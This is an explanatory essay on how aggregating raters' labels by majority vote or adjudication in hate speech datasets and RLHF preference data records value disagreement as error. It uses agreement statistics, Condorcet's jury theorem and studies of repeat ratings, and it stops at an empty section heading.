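# How majority voting and adjudication turn value disagreement between raters into apparent error

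## How several ratings become one label

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching human judgments to examples so that a machine-learning system can learn to reproduce those judgments. The people who judge, called raters, mark comments as hateful or harmless, scans as healthy or diseased, or one chatbot answer as better than another. Any rater can make a mistake, so a project often collects several ratings of each item and then applies a rule that reduces them to one label. This step is called aggregation, and for many tasks nobody objects to it. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, accepts aggregation for deciding whether an image contains a bird but doubts it for deciding whether a comment is toxic.

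Suppose five raters read the comment "People of that religion should not be allowed to teach children" and decide whether it is hateful. Three say yes, two say no, and the team stores the label "hateful", which is what anyone who later opens the dataset sees. If the team keeps the two dissenting ratings at all, they are treated as wrong answers.

Researchers often find splits like this when they look for them. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five ratings for each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter. Raters could choose only "offensive" or "not offensive". All five agreed on about 43% of the tweets, and about 28% split three to two. The majority rated one of the divided tweets, "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", not offensive. The team had reworded it slightly so that it couldn't be traced. The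 28% is not a rate for Twitter as a whole, because the team deliberately over-sampled tweets on which five classifiers had disagreed.

### Recruitment, guidelines and ratings

A labelling project starts by choosing raters. Leonardelli and colleagues hired native speakers from the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Other projects use volunteers, contractors or specialists. Usually the only record of the raters is a list of anonymous numbers, sometimes with an age, a gender and a language, and often even that is missing. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviews 135 hate speech datasets and finds that 78 give no information about who the raters were. Three include political leaning, which could well matter when rating a comment about religion and schools.

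The label can depend on which raters happen to be picked. If 60% of the population would call a comment hateful, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will still call it "not hateful" about 32% of the time. Readers can't tell from the published label whether the raters' majority matched the population's.

Next the raters get written guidelines, with a definition, some examples and rulings on hard cases. The project keeps these rules but not the judgments raters would have made without them. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give an example from the 2002 guidelines of ACE, a programme for extracting facts from text. Those guidelines told raters to treat geographic relations as static. For a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", the correct label therefore placed her in the capital, though on one clear reading she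 had just left it. Raters who follow such a rule will agree with each other, and Aroyo and Welty concluded that ever more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving the data. This conclusion does not hold for every project, because a company that wants one policy applied evenly has a reason to overrule its raters' private definitions. It should then treat the labels as a record of its policy rather than of the raters' opinions.

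Each rater then works alone. For every rating, the software can save the rater's ID number, the item, the category chosen and the time taken. It saves the rater's reason only if the team asks for one. It doesn't record hesitation, so a rater who nearly chose the other category leaves the same entry as one who had no doubt.

The number of ratings per item also limits what anyone can learn from them later. Aroyo and Welty, who asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed, needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the spread of answers stabilized, and thought the number would vary with the subject. Hate speech projects use far fewer. HateXplain, a widely used collection of 20,148 posts, has three ratings per post, each "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of its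 training posts, but they concede that three ratings are too few to distinguish a real difference in raters' thresholds from one person's misreading.

### The agreement check

Before merging the ratings, most careful teams measure how far the raters agree. The plain percentage misleads when one category dominates: two people who answer "not hateful" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters who judge the same items, corrects for this:

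κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept to their usual proportion of "hateful" and "not hateful" labels but assigned them at random. On the resulting scale, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). An invented example with 100 comments shows how much the correction for chance can lower the agreement score.

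| | Rater B: hateful | Rater B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: hateful | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Rater A: not hateful | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The raters agree on 15 + 65 = 80 comments, so P_o = 0.80. By chance, both would say "hateful" on 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 of the comments and both would say "not hateful" on 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, which makes P_e = 0.62. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47.

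On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.47 counts as "moderate" agreement. Krippendorff, whose related coefficient alpha is also widely used, treats labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) point out in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that such cut-offs are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

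For more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs that agree. Five raters form ten pairs. On the comment about religious teachers, the three who said yes form three agreeing pairs and the two who said no form one, so the item scores 4/10, below the 5/10 that raters tossing coins would average. All five raters thought hard about the question, but their split lowers the coefficient just as much as the same split from careless clicking would.

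A low kappa does not show why raters disagreed. The twenty disagreements in the table could come from a tired Rater B who clicked "not hateful" to finish the batch. They could also come from unclear text. Leonardelli and colleagues found many such cases among their divided tweets, including one that wished somebody had thrown "this clowns bike off the bridge", which nobody can judge without knowing who the clown was and what came before. Or both raters could have read all hundred comments carefully and understood them the same way, with Rater A counting contempt for a group as hate and Rater B requiring a threat. Rater A says "hateful" more often than Rater B, but either Rater B's tiredness or a difference in standards would produce that pattern. James lists vague instructions, poor training and the subjectivity of the task among the possible causes of low agreement, and adds that high agreement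 can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines.

The cause of disagreement matters because teams act on the agreement coefficient. Klie and colleagues describe the usual remedies: returning the batch to the raters, rewriting the guidelines, merging categories that raters confuse, and dropping raters who often deviate. Dropping Rater B makes sense if B was clicking blindly, but if B has a stricter idea of hatred, it raises kappa by removing an opinion. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a polemical review of 346 papers on data labelling, objects that agreement coefficients reward the suppression of honest differences. The formula only compares labels, but the objection fits a project that treats a higher kappa as a goal in itself. A published coefficient also gives readers one number for the whole dataset and no way to find the items on which raters disagreed.

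### Aggregation, training and scoring

Majority voting reduces the five ratings to one label by choosing the category with the most ratings, on the reasoning that independent mistakes tend to cancel out. The main alternative is adjudication, in which an expert, a further rater or a discussion settles the conflict. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 48 use a simple majority, 27 use raters from outside the original pool, and eight use meetings to resolve disagreements. Nine exclude the items on which raters disagreed, which would remove the comment about religious teachers.

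The result is the gold label, which later users of the data treat as correct. It is usually a hard label, meaning a single category with no record of how the raters split. A soft label would keep the shares, such as 60% and 40% for a three-to-two vote. Some projects publish the individual ratings next to the gold label. When they don't, users can't tell a three-to-two vote from a five-to-nil one. Leonardelli and colleagues kept the split for their tweets. If they had kept only the majority labels, 9,280 of their 53,765 ratings, about 17%, would have been lost because they disagreed with the majority.

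*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of Arabic language technology, argues that if 40% of Arabic speakers find a statement offensive and 60% do not, the split is a fact about those communities, and a gold label of "not hate speech" erases it. This holds for a population, but a three-to-two vote by five raters on one comment is weak evidence of a 60/40 split in any group.

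During training, a classifier assigns each category a probability for the comment, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the gold label. If it gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6, it matches the share of raters who chose that label, but its penalty is still −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The penalty would be the same if all five raters had chosen "hateful", with no disagreement to justify the uncertainty. Further training pushes the probability towards 1.

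Scoring also reduces each test item's ratings to one label. If three of five raters call a comment hateful, a classifier that answers "not hateful" is marked wrong even though two raters agree with it, and the error lowers accuracy as much as missing a death threat would. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors fall on items the raters disagreed about. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a standard classifier on HateXplain's majority labels and measured 69% accuracy overall, with 80% on posts where the raters had agreed and 58% on the rest. The 58% figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from bad classification and how much from defensible answers that were outvoted.

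### Pairwise choices and reward models

Chatbot developers collect judgments in a different form. Raters see one prompt with two responses, A and B, and pick the one they prefer. The stored record consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. From many such records developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score r; those scores then steer the further training of the chatbot. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

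P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that a rater chooses response A depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for response A gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the choices raters actually made become more probable under the formula. This basic version has no term for the rater, so each response has one score whoever is judging. When two people want different things from an answer, their choices push that score in opposite directions. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that this produces the same false certainty they found in their classifier. They present this as a hypothesis, since they tested only one boundary in one hate speech dataset and no reward models.

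### How researchers came to doubt the single label

Aroyo and Welty made the best-known early case against the single label while studying a task that had little to do with values. They asked raters to name medical relations in sentences. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents (a contrast medium for scans) showed signs of a skin and tissue disease. Some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both looked reasonable, and most experts could not apply the distinction when reading. From cases like this, Aroyo and Welty drew up seven "myths" of human annotation, including the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is a sign of bad data. Their alternative, crowd truth, records how many raters chose each relation. It still counts a rater as low quality if they repeatedly disagree with the crowd and do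 not generally agree with any other individual rater.

The gadolinium sentence does not support their further claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. When raters cannot tell two overlapping categories apart, it shows that the categories were badly defined, which is a useful but much narrower finding.

Perspectivism, a research programme built on this doubt, holds that datasets and models should keep differing judgments instead of reducing them to one truth. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, trace the framework to work by Basile and colleagues in 2021. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, set it out for machine learning in general, including medicine, and distinguish a weak version from a strong one. Under weak perspectivism,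 a project gathers many ratings per item but may merge them afterwards, even by majority vote, so the project that merged five ratings into the single label "hateful" could count as weakly perspectivist. Under strong perspectivism, a project keeps using the separate ratings through training and evaluation.

One argument against majority voting is that the majority label may represent hardly anyone. In a study where 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, no radiologist matched the majority on more than 89% of them. But the same result would appear if each radiologist made mistakes on about 11% or more of the images, so counting departures from the majority doesn't distinguish genuine disagreement from error.

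In 2022, Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between ratings. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The term covers ambiguous items, uncertain raters, genuine disagreement, and questions with more than one right answer, but not errors such as those from lapses of attention. Value disagreement is only one part of this variation. It occurs when raters read the item the same way and know the same facts, but rate it differently because they apply different standards. Plank also called separating error from real variation an important challenge that the field had largely overlooked.

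The two raters who said the comment about religious teachers was not hateful show why it is hard to tell when an outvoted rater is wrong. Suppose one skimmed the comment, missed the word "not", and took it for a defence of religious teachers. He would withdraw his rating on a second look, which makes it a slip. The other read every word and would answer the same way next week, because she reserves "hateful" for slurs and threats. Both ratings appear in the data as "not hateful", with the same majority against them.

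## When a dissenting rating is an error

The rater who missed the word "not" made a mistake regardless of the project's purpose. Whether the rater who reserves "hateful" for slurs and threats also made one depends on what the project hired her to do. If a company hired her to apply its policy, and the policy covers calls to bar people from a job because of their religion, she got the comment wrong, however carefully she read it. Her rating could hardly be wrong if a polling firm had paid her for her own opinion.

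Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, complains that chatbot developers rarely say which of these jobs their raters have. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.) He distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. These roles apply equally well to labeling hate speech and rating chatbot answers.

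### What the rater was hired to do

Under extension, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every item themselves. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would, and designers who disagree with a rating have no reason to let it stand. The vote among the five raters therefore doesn't settle the label. If the designers reserve "hateful" for slurs and threats, the three raters in the majority are wrong, and the rater who skimmed the comment chose the right label by accident. A hard label suits this role, and so does checking raters against gold labels that the designers wrote. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

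Some ratings answer a factual question, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine. A dissenting rating is an error if it gets that fact wrong, but being outvoted doesn't prove the rating wrong, since one pharmacist may be right against four people who guessed. A majority label is defensible for such questions if the raters judge independently and each is right more often than not.

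The evidence may also concern what a population thinks, for example whether people in a given country would find a joke offensive. A rater who reports her own reaction then supplies one data point among many, and being outvoted doesn't make her report false. If she was asked "Would most people find this offensive?", her answer is a prediction about other people and could be wrong. For population views, Coyne rejects hard labels and recommends reporting the share of raters on each side. He also advises against checking the ratings with gold labels or agreement coefficients, because raters who represent a divided population ought to disagree.

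Authority is the least familiar role. The raters decide how the system should behave, and their decision binds the designers because of whom the raters represent. An outvoted rater has lost a vote but hasn't made a mistake. Coyne doesn't think a lone crowd worker has this authority. The group must be representative or randomly chosen, and the designers must consent to follow it. The choice of aggregation rule is then a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, partly because people who lose on one issue may win on the next, though this doesn't help a minority that loses every time. A project could therefore publish the same hard label under extension or authority, but the label would imply that the dissenters were wrong only under extension.

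Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Raters have authority because they represent the public independently of the designers' wishes. Designers remove that independence when they choose raters who agree with them, train raters on their own worked examples, or overrule raters who deviate. If a company recruited a representative sample of a thousand citizens and then dismissed everyone who differed from its own staff on a quarter of the test items, the remaining raters might still match the census on age and sex, but they would no longer represent what the public thinks about hate. If the company then announced that the public had set its rules, it would be presenting its own decision as the public's and shifting some of the responsibility for it onto them.

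Other mixtures can work. A jury has authority because it is a random selection of citizens, and its verdict also counts as evidence of what happened. If designers want their raters to track an outside fact or the views of a community, the raters have the same task whether their ratings serve as an extension of the designers' judgment or as evidence.

Many instructions don't say whether raters should apply someone else's standard or their own. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whose idea of harmless to use. One rater may have applied what she took to be company policy while another gave his own opinion. If their ratings differ, nobody can say which of them erred, because they answered different questions.

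### Five reasons for a dissenting rating

Even when the role is clear, a rater can dissent for several reasons. The simplest is a slip. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked raters whether a statement about Jesuits in Asia followed from a short passage. One rater answered that it did, because "the speaker does not understand". The passage has no speaker, and the rater later rejected this answer.

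A rater may also lack relevant knowledge. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two raters who check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. One knows medicine and marks it true, while the other marks it false and does so again when the claim reappears.

When a text is ambiguous, the problem is the item itself. "Oh, that's just perfect" can be thanks or sarcasm, and without the surrounding conversation a rater can only guess. In another invented example from Chew and colleagues, two raters each judge this sentence twice, and both change their minds about whether it is offensive.

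Some raters have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same exchange three times. A user typed "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The rater gave the reply 10, then 50, then 100 out of 100. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that people asked the same political question months apart often answered almost at random.

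The remaining case is value disagreement. Two raters both understand the comment "You're being ridiculous", but one rates it offensive and the other doesn't, because they have different standards for what counts as offensive. Each gives the same rating when shown the comment again and stands by it on review. A contested item is one that raters answer differently because their standards differ.

A slip is an error whatever the rater's role. Missing knowledge makes a rating wrong when the question is factual, but a survey of what people believe should include uninformed raters too. A rating of an ambiguous text, or one from a rater with no settled preference, is better described as uninformative, because counting it as a vote overstates how firm the rater's view is. Whether a disagreement about values involves an error depends on the rater's role.

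A team that goes back to its raters can expect different results from each source of dissent:

| Reason for the dissent | Same question some weeks later | After reading other raters' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes | Rater withdraws the rating |
| Missing knowledge | Stays, unless the rater has learned the fact | Rater withdraws it if a reason supplies the fact |
| Ambiguous text | May change with the reading | Rater may accept both labels |
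| No settled preference | Changes without a pattern | Could go either way |
| Value disagreement | Stays | Rater keeps the rating |

### Asking the same rater again

An easier way to test whether a dissenting rating is an error is to show the rater the same item again after enough time to forget the first answer. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched language technology's main archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported doing this. Many of the others, though, had no need for the test. They proposed considering the results alongside agreement between raters. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, the item probably divides people by perspective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless.

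To test this, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items with high disagreement from each of four datasets. One was Leonardelli and colleagues' collection of offensive tweets. In the others, raters judged the sentiment of a text, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a word such as "it" refers to anything. Thirty US crowd workers began the task, and 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

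| Task | Two raters give the same answer | One rater repeats their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether a sentence follows | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers | 76.2% | 80.5% |

The raters changed about a quarter of their answers within two weeks. They had only two labels to choose from on the tweets, and a repeat rate of 74.4% is about what would result if every rater had a settled answer to each tweet but entered the other label 15% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.745).

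If raters were interchangeable, two different raters would agree about as often as one rater agrees with herself, so only the gap between the two columns points to lasting differences between people. For the offensive tweets, the gap is 6 percentage points. Raters gave different answers in about 32% of comparisons, but most of those disagreements could have come from raters who would also have given a different answer if asked again. The gap is 14 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually consider the more objective task. These are raw percentages from 16 people and from items that had already caused trouble, so they don't describe ordinary tweets, but they do make it risky to treat every disagreement as a difference in values.

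The attempt to sort items by the cause of disagreement failed. Two postdoctoral researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement with each other was 0.26 for the offensive tweets and 0.02 for the referring words, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even after they settled their differences, their labels were not significantly related to how often raters agreed with each other or with themselves, and Abercrombie and colleagues concede that the experiment did not validate their scheme. The scheme may be wrong, or experts may be unable to tell from a text why other people disagree about it, in which case adjudicators may be unable to tell either.

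Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset other researchers had collected by asking people to score chatbot responses. In 683 cases the same rater had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The team examined 44 of these inconsistent cases in which prompt and response matched exactly. They classed 25, including a greeting, as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the rater had formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers sorted the cases by content, so the result depends on their view that a greeting gives nobody a reason for a preference. Since all 44 cases were chosen from inconsistent ones, the 25 don't show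 how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

A rater's scores can change with the wording of a prompt, as they can over time. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, raters sometimes scored two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 17% of those pairs of scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

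Dropping inconsistent raters to reduce error also shifts the labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, though, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

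A rater may change a label because she has come to understand the categories better, so a changed label does not always correct a slip. The first label may have been her considered view at the time. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), the same raters labelled the same texts before and after the main body of work, a design that can detect learning.

A repeated answer is better evidence of a rater's view than a single answer. If a rater dissents twice on the same item without remembering the first answer, inattention can explain both dissents only if the rater's attention lapsed both times. At the 15% rate worked out above, only about 3% of matching pairs would consist of two stray answers.

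Repetition can't rule out a stable misunderstanding, however. Chew and colleagues write the label that a rater believes to be right as

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the shared interpretation of item j, and δ_ij is rater i's lasting departure from it. The label the rater enters also depends on the item's difficulty (β_j), the rater's lasting habits (ρ_i) and passing lapses (σ_ijt, where t is the occasion). Only the lapses vary between occasions. A different interpretation and a bad habit both persist, and on a single item they produce the same steady dissent. In Chew and colleagues' example, two raters consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it. She marks "Whatever you say, boss" as not offensive both times she rates it, as would a rater who noticed the sarcasm but didn't find it offensive.

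Vague criteria cause the same problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will be perfectly consistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check will reveal that they are answering different questions. If the designers meant "informative", they should rewrite the question before treating the split as a difference in values.

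### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

A team has to ask raters for their reasons to tell whether a dissenting rater made a mistake, such as missing a joke, or applied a different standard. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected reasons for 500 items from natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The four raters were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They could choose more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs.

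At least a month later, the same four raters saw every pair of label and reason for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgments on 1,933 pairs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if none of the raters who chose it still accept their own reasons for it, so the other raters' judgments can't make it an error.

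The results can differ from those of a vote. In one example, the passage was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the passage mentions cents and not dollars. A month later, two colleagues accepted that reason, but the rater who had given it did not, presumably having noticed that a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum. The label counted as an error even though half the judges would have kept it.

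The raters stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons, or 89%. They had given the 500 items 878 labels, counting each label once per item however many raters chose it. In 129 of these cases, every rater who had chosen the label withdrew it. Removing the withdrawn ratings raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so much of the disagreement persisted after the raters reviewed their own work. The team had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed, so the proportions would be different in an ordinary sample.

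Alpha reached 0.69 when the other three raters' judgments decided which reasons to keep. That increase is less impressive, because removing whatever the other raters reject tends to raise agreement among the remaining ratings. On a question of values, this filter would amount to a second majority vote.

Lack of support was a weak sign that a label was an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few raters had chosen them, and 42 of the 100 most suspect were errors. Random picking would have found about 15. Someone still defended each of the other 58, so a project that discarded all 100 as mistakes would have been wrong about most of them, on a task that hardly involves values. GPT-4, a 2023 language model that was also given the raters' reasons, found 46 errors in its top 100.

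Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data under two definitions of error. The odds of a rater departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on the rest, but the odds of a rater giving a reason that they later rejected were about a third lower. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify the ambiguous items. Even so, the reversal suggests that raters who disagreed with the consensus on an ambiguous item often had an interpretation they were prepared to defend.

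Raters who choose the same label can also differ in their reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2026) reports that raters who used the same type of reasoning gave more similar explanations than raters who agreed only on the label.

This test has an advantage over simple repetition for the rater who misses sarcasm, because a colleague's reason may point it out and she can then withdraw her rating. It works only if somebody has written down the point she missed. Raters may also give in to the number of reasons on the other side, since anonymity hides who wrote them but not how many there are.

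Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried the method on one task in English, and each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. At the same pace, four raters would need roughly 6,600 hours for a collection the size of HateXplain. A team could save most of that time by returning only to the items on which its raters disagreed.

### A consistent rater with a discriminatory standard

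Suppose one of the two raters who called the comment about religious teachers "not hateful" did so because he thinks members of that religion should be kept away from children. He read the whole comment, gives the same answer a month later, and keeps to it after reading the other raters' reasons. Part of his dissent may rest on false beliefs about the religion, which evidence could in principle correct. But if he would want them kept away from children whatever the evidence showed, he differs from the majority in his values, and both tests will confirm this.

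Under extension, the rater is wrong if the designers count religious exclusion as hateful. In a survey of public opinion, his rating is accurate, and leaving it out would understate support for the ban. Whether he is wrong under authority is less clear. Coyne requires a representative's view of harmfulness to be reasonable, which gives a project some ground for rejecting his, but someone then has to decide what counts as reasonable.

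Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that hatefulness, unlike offence, is not a matter of opinion. Only the reader can report how offended they feel. But whether a statement is racist or sexist depends on whether it carries a stereotype or discriminates against a group, and the norms of a society at a given time determine that. On this view, the question about religious teachers has a correct answer, and the rater who wants them banned gets it wrong. They conclude that differences between individual raters reflect only how much a statement offends each of them, and are irrelevant to whether it is hateful.

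Cercas Curry and colleagues don't trust majorities either. A rater who has never been the target of a prejudice may not recognize it, and in their view no guideline can make up for the missing experience. They cite Larimore and colleagues (2021), who found white raters far less competent than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. Most of a panel could take "women need to be protected" as a compliment. Cercas Curry and colleagues want a minority's dissent to count for more when the minority has experienced the prejudice and the majority hasn't. Under their argument, the rater who would ban the teachers should therefore count for less, and a rater who shares the teachers' religion should count for more.

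Cercas Curry and colleagues advise labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting raters with relevant experience, and letting other raters say when they lack it. Separate labels would help, because a rater could admit that the comment discriminates and still report that it doesn't offend him. The claim that hate has a ground truth is harder to apply. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that social norms are fuzzy at their borders, where much of this research takes place, and that a project may not even know which raters are competent to judge an item. Calling some raters less competent also presupposes a correct answer, which is what raters dispute on a contested item. Their test would also make the woman who reserves "hateful" for slurs and threats as wrong as the man who wants the ban, though she shares none of his prejudice, because the comment discriminates whether or not it threatens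 anyone.

A perspectivist can ask whose norms supply the ground truth. Plank raises the same question about labelling in general, because the usual idea of reliable data assumes that labels follow a given standard. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, argue that reconciling different interpretations is untenable where a task depends on subjective judgment, and that datasets should preserve the disagreement. Norms also change, as Cercas Curry and colleagues themselves stress. If a project publishes each rating with some background on the rater, as Plank recommends, later users can apply a new standard to the old data. Preserving ratings also protects the targets of prejudice. If three of the five raters had wanted the ban, majority voting would have stored the comment as "not hateful" and dropped the objections.

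This is a good argument for keeping the discriminatory rating on record, but it doesn't show that anyone should train a system on that rating. If a team turns the five ratings into a soft label, the man who wants the ban contributes a fifth of the target, the same share as a rater who would lose their job because of it. Plank limits label variation to plausible ratings, but somebody still has to decide whether his is plausible. Repeat ratings and written reasons can establish that he means what he says. A team that wants to exclude him needs a standard from elsewhere, such as a law against religious discrimination, and should state it openly instead of recording his rating as inattention.

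## What majority vote assumes and whose judgments it drops

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers. He assumed that one of the answers is correct and that each voter picks it more often than not. He also assumed that the voters judge independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

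For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If each of three voters is right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five voters, the probabilities that exactly five, four and three are right add up to 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309, or 83.7%.

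If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the result worse. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right that raters often miss a prejudice they have never faced, hiring more raters who haven't faced it could make a project's labels worse.

Shared mistakes also make majority vote less accurate than the theorem predicts. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on most comments but only 30% of the time on the fifth of comments that contain an easily missed joke. Their average is still 70%. But if one rater misses a joke, the next probably will too, so the majority of five raters is right 78.6% of the time, instead of the 83.7% expected if their mistakes were independent. A thousand raters would be right only about 80% of the time, because the majority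 would get nearly all the jokes wrong.

### Two standards in one pool

Majority vote assumes that each item has one correct answer. That assumption fails on a contested item, but the vote still converges on a single label. In an invented example, 70% of a large pool of raters hold standard A, under which contempt for a group makes a comment hateful, and 30% hold standard B, which requires a slur or a threat. Everyone misapplies their own standard 10% of the time. The comment about religious teachers is hateful under A but not under B.

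A randomly chosen rater calls the comment hateful, which is A's answer, with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The 0.63 comes from A's supporters who apply their standard properly, and the 0.03 from B's supporters who slip. On a comment that both standards classify the same way, a random rater gives the shared answer with probability 0.9. Putting these two probabilities into Condorcet's formula gives the following results:

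| Raters per item | Standards agree: majority gives the shared answer | Contested item: majority gives A's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 78.0% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Where the standards agree, adding raters removes slips, as Condorcet predicted. On contested items, it also removes almost all trace of the 30% who support B from the majority labels. With five raters, B's answer still wins 22% of the time, but only when the draw happens to include enough of B's supporters or enough of A's supporters slip. With 101 raters, it almost never wins. The individual ratings would split about 67 to 34, but the majority labels don't show that division. The same calculation applies when raters vote between two chatbot responses.

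About four in five of the discarded ratings in this example are considered judgments. B's answer gets 34% of the ratings, of which 27 percentage points come from B's supporters applying their standard properly and 7 from A's supporters making a mistake. A project that scored its raters against the majority labels would count all of these ratings as inaccurate. By standard B, a random rater gives the right answer only 34% of the time, so the theorem works in reverse, and each additional pair of raters makes the wrong label more likely.

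A project can choose a threshold other than a majority. Wang and colleagues mention hate speech datasets that mark a post as hateful once the number of "hateful" ratings passes a set limit. Suppose the 30% are the stricter raters and two votes out of five are enough. The label then follows the minority on 55% of contested comments, up from 22% under majority vote. But harmless comments, on which both standards agree, are labeled "hateful" 8.1% of the time instead of 0.9%. The lower threshold also leaves no record that the raters applied two different standards.

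### How often raters lose the vote

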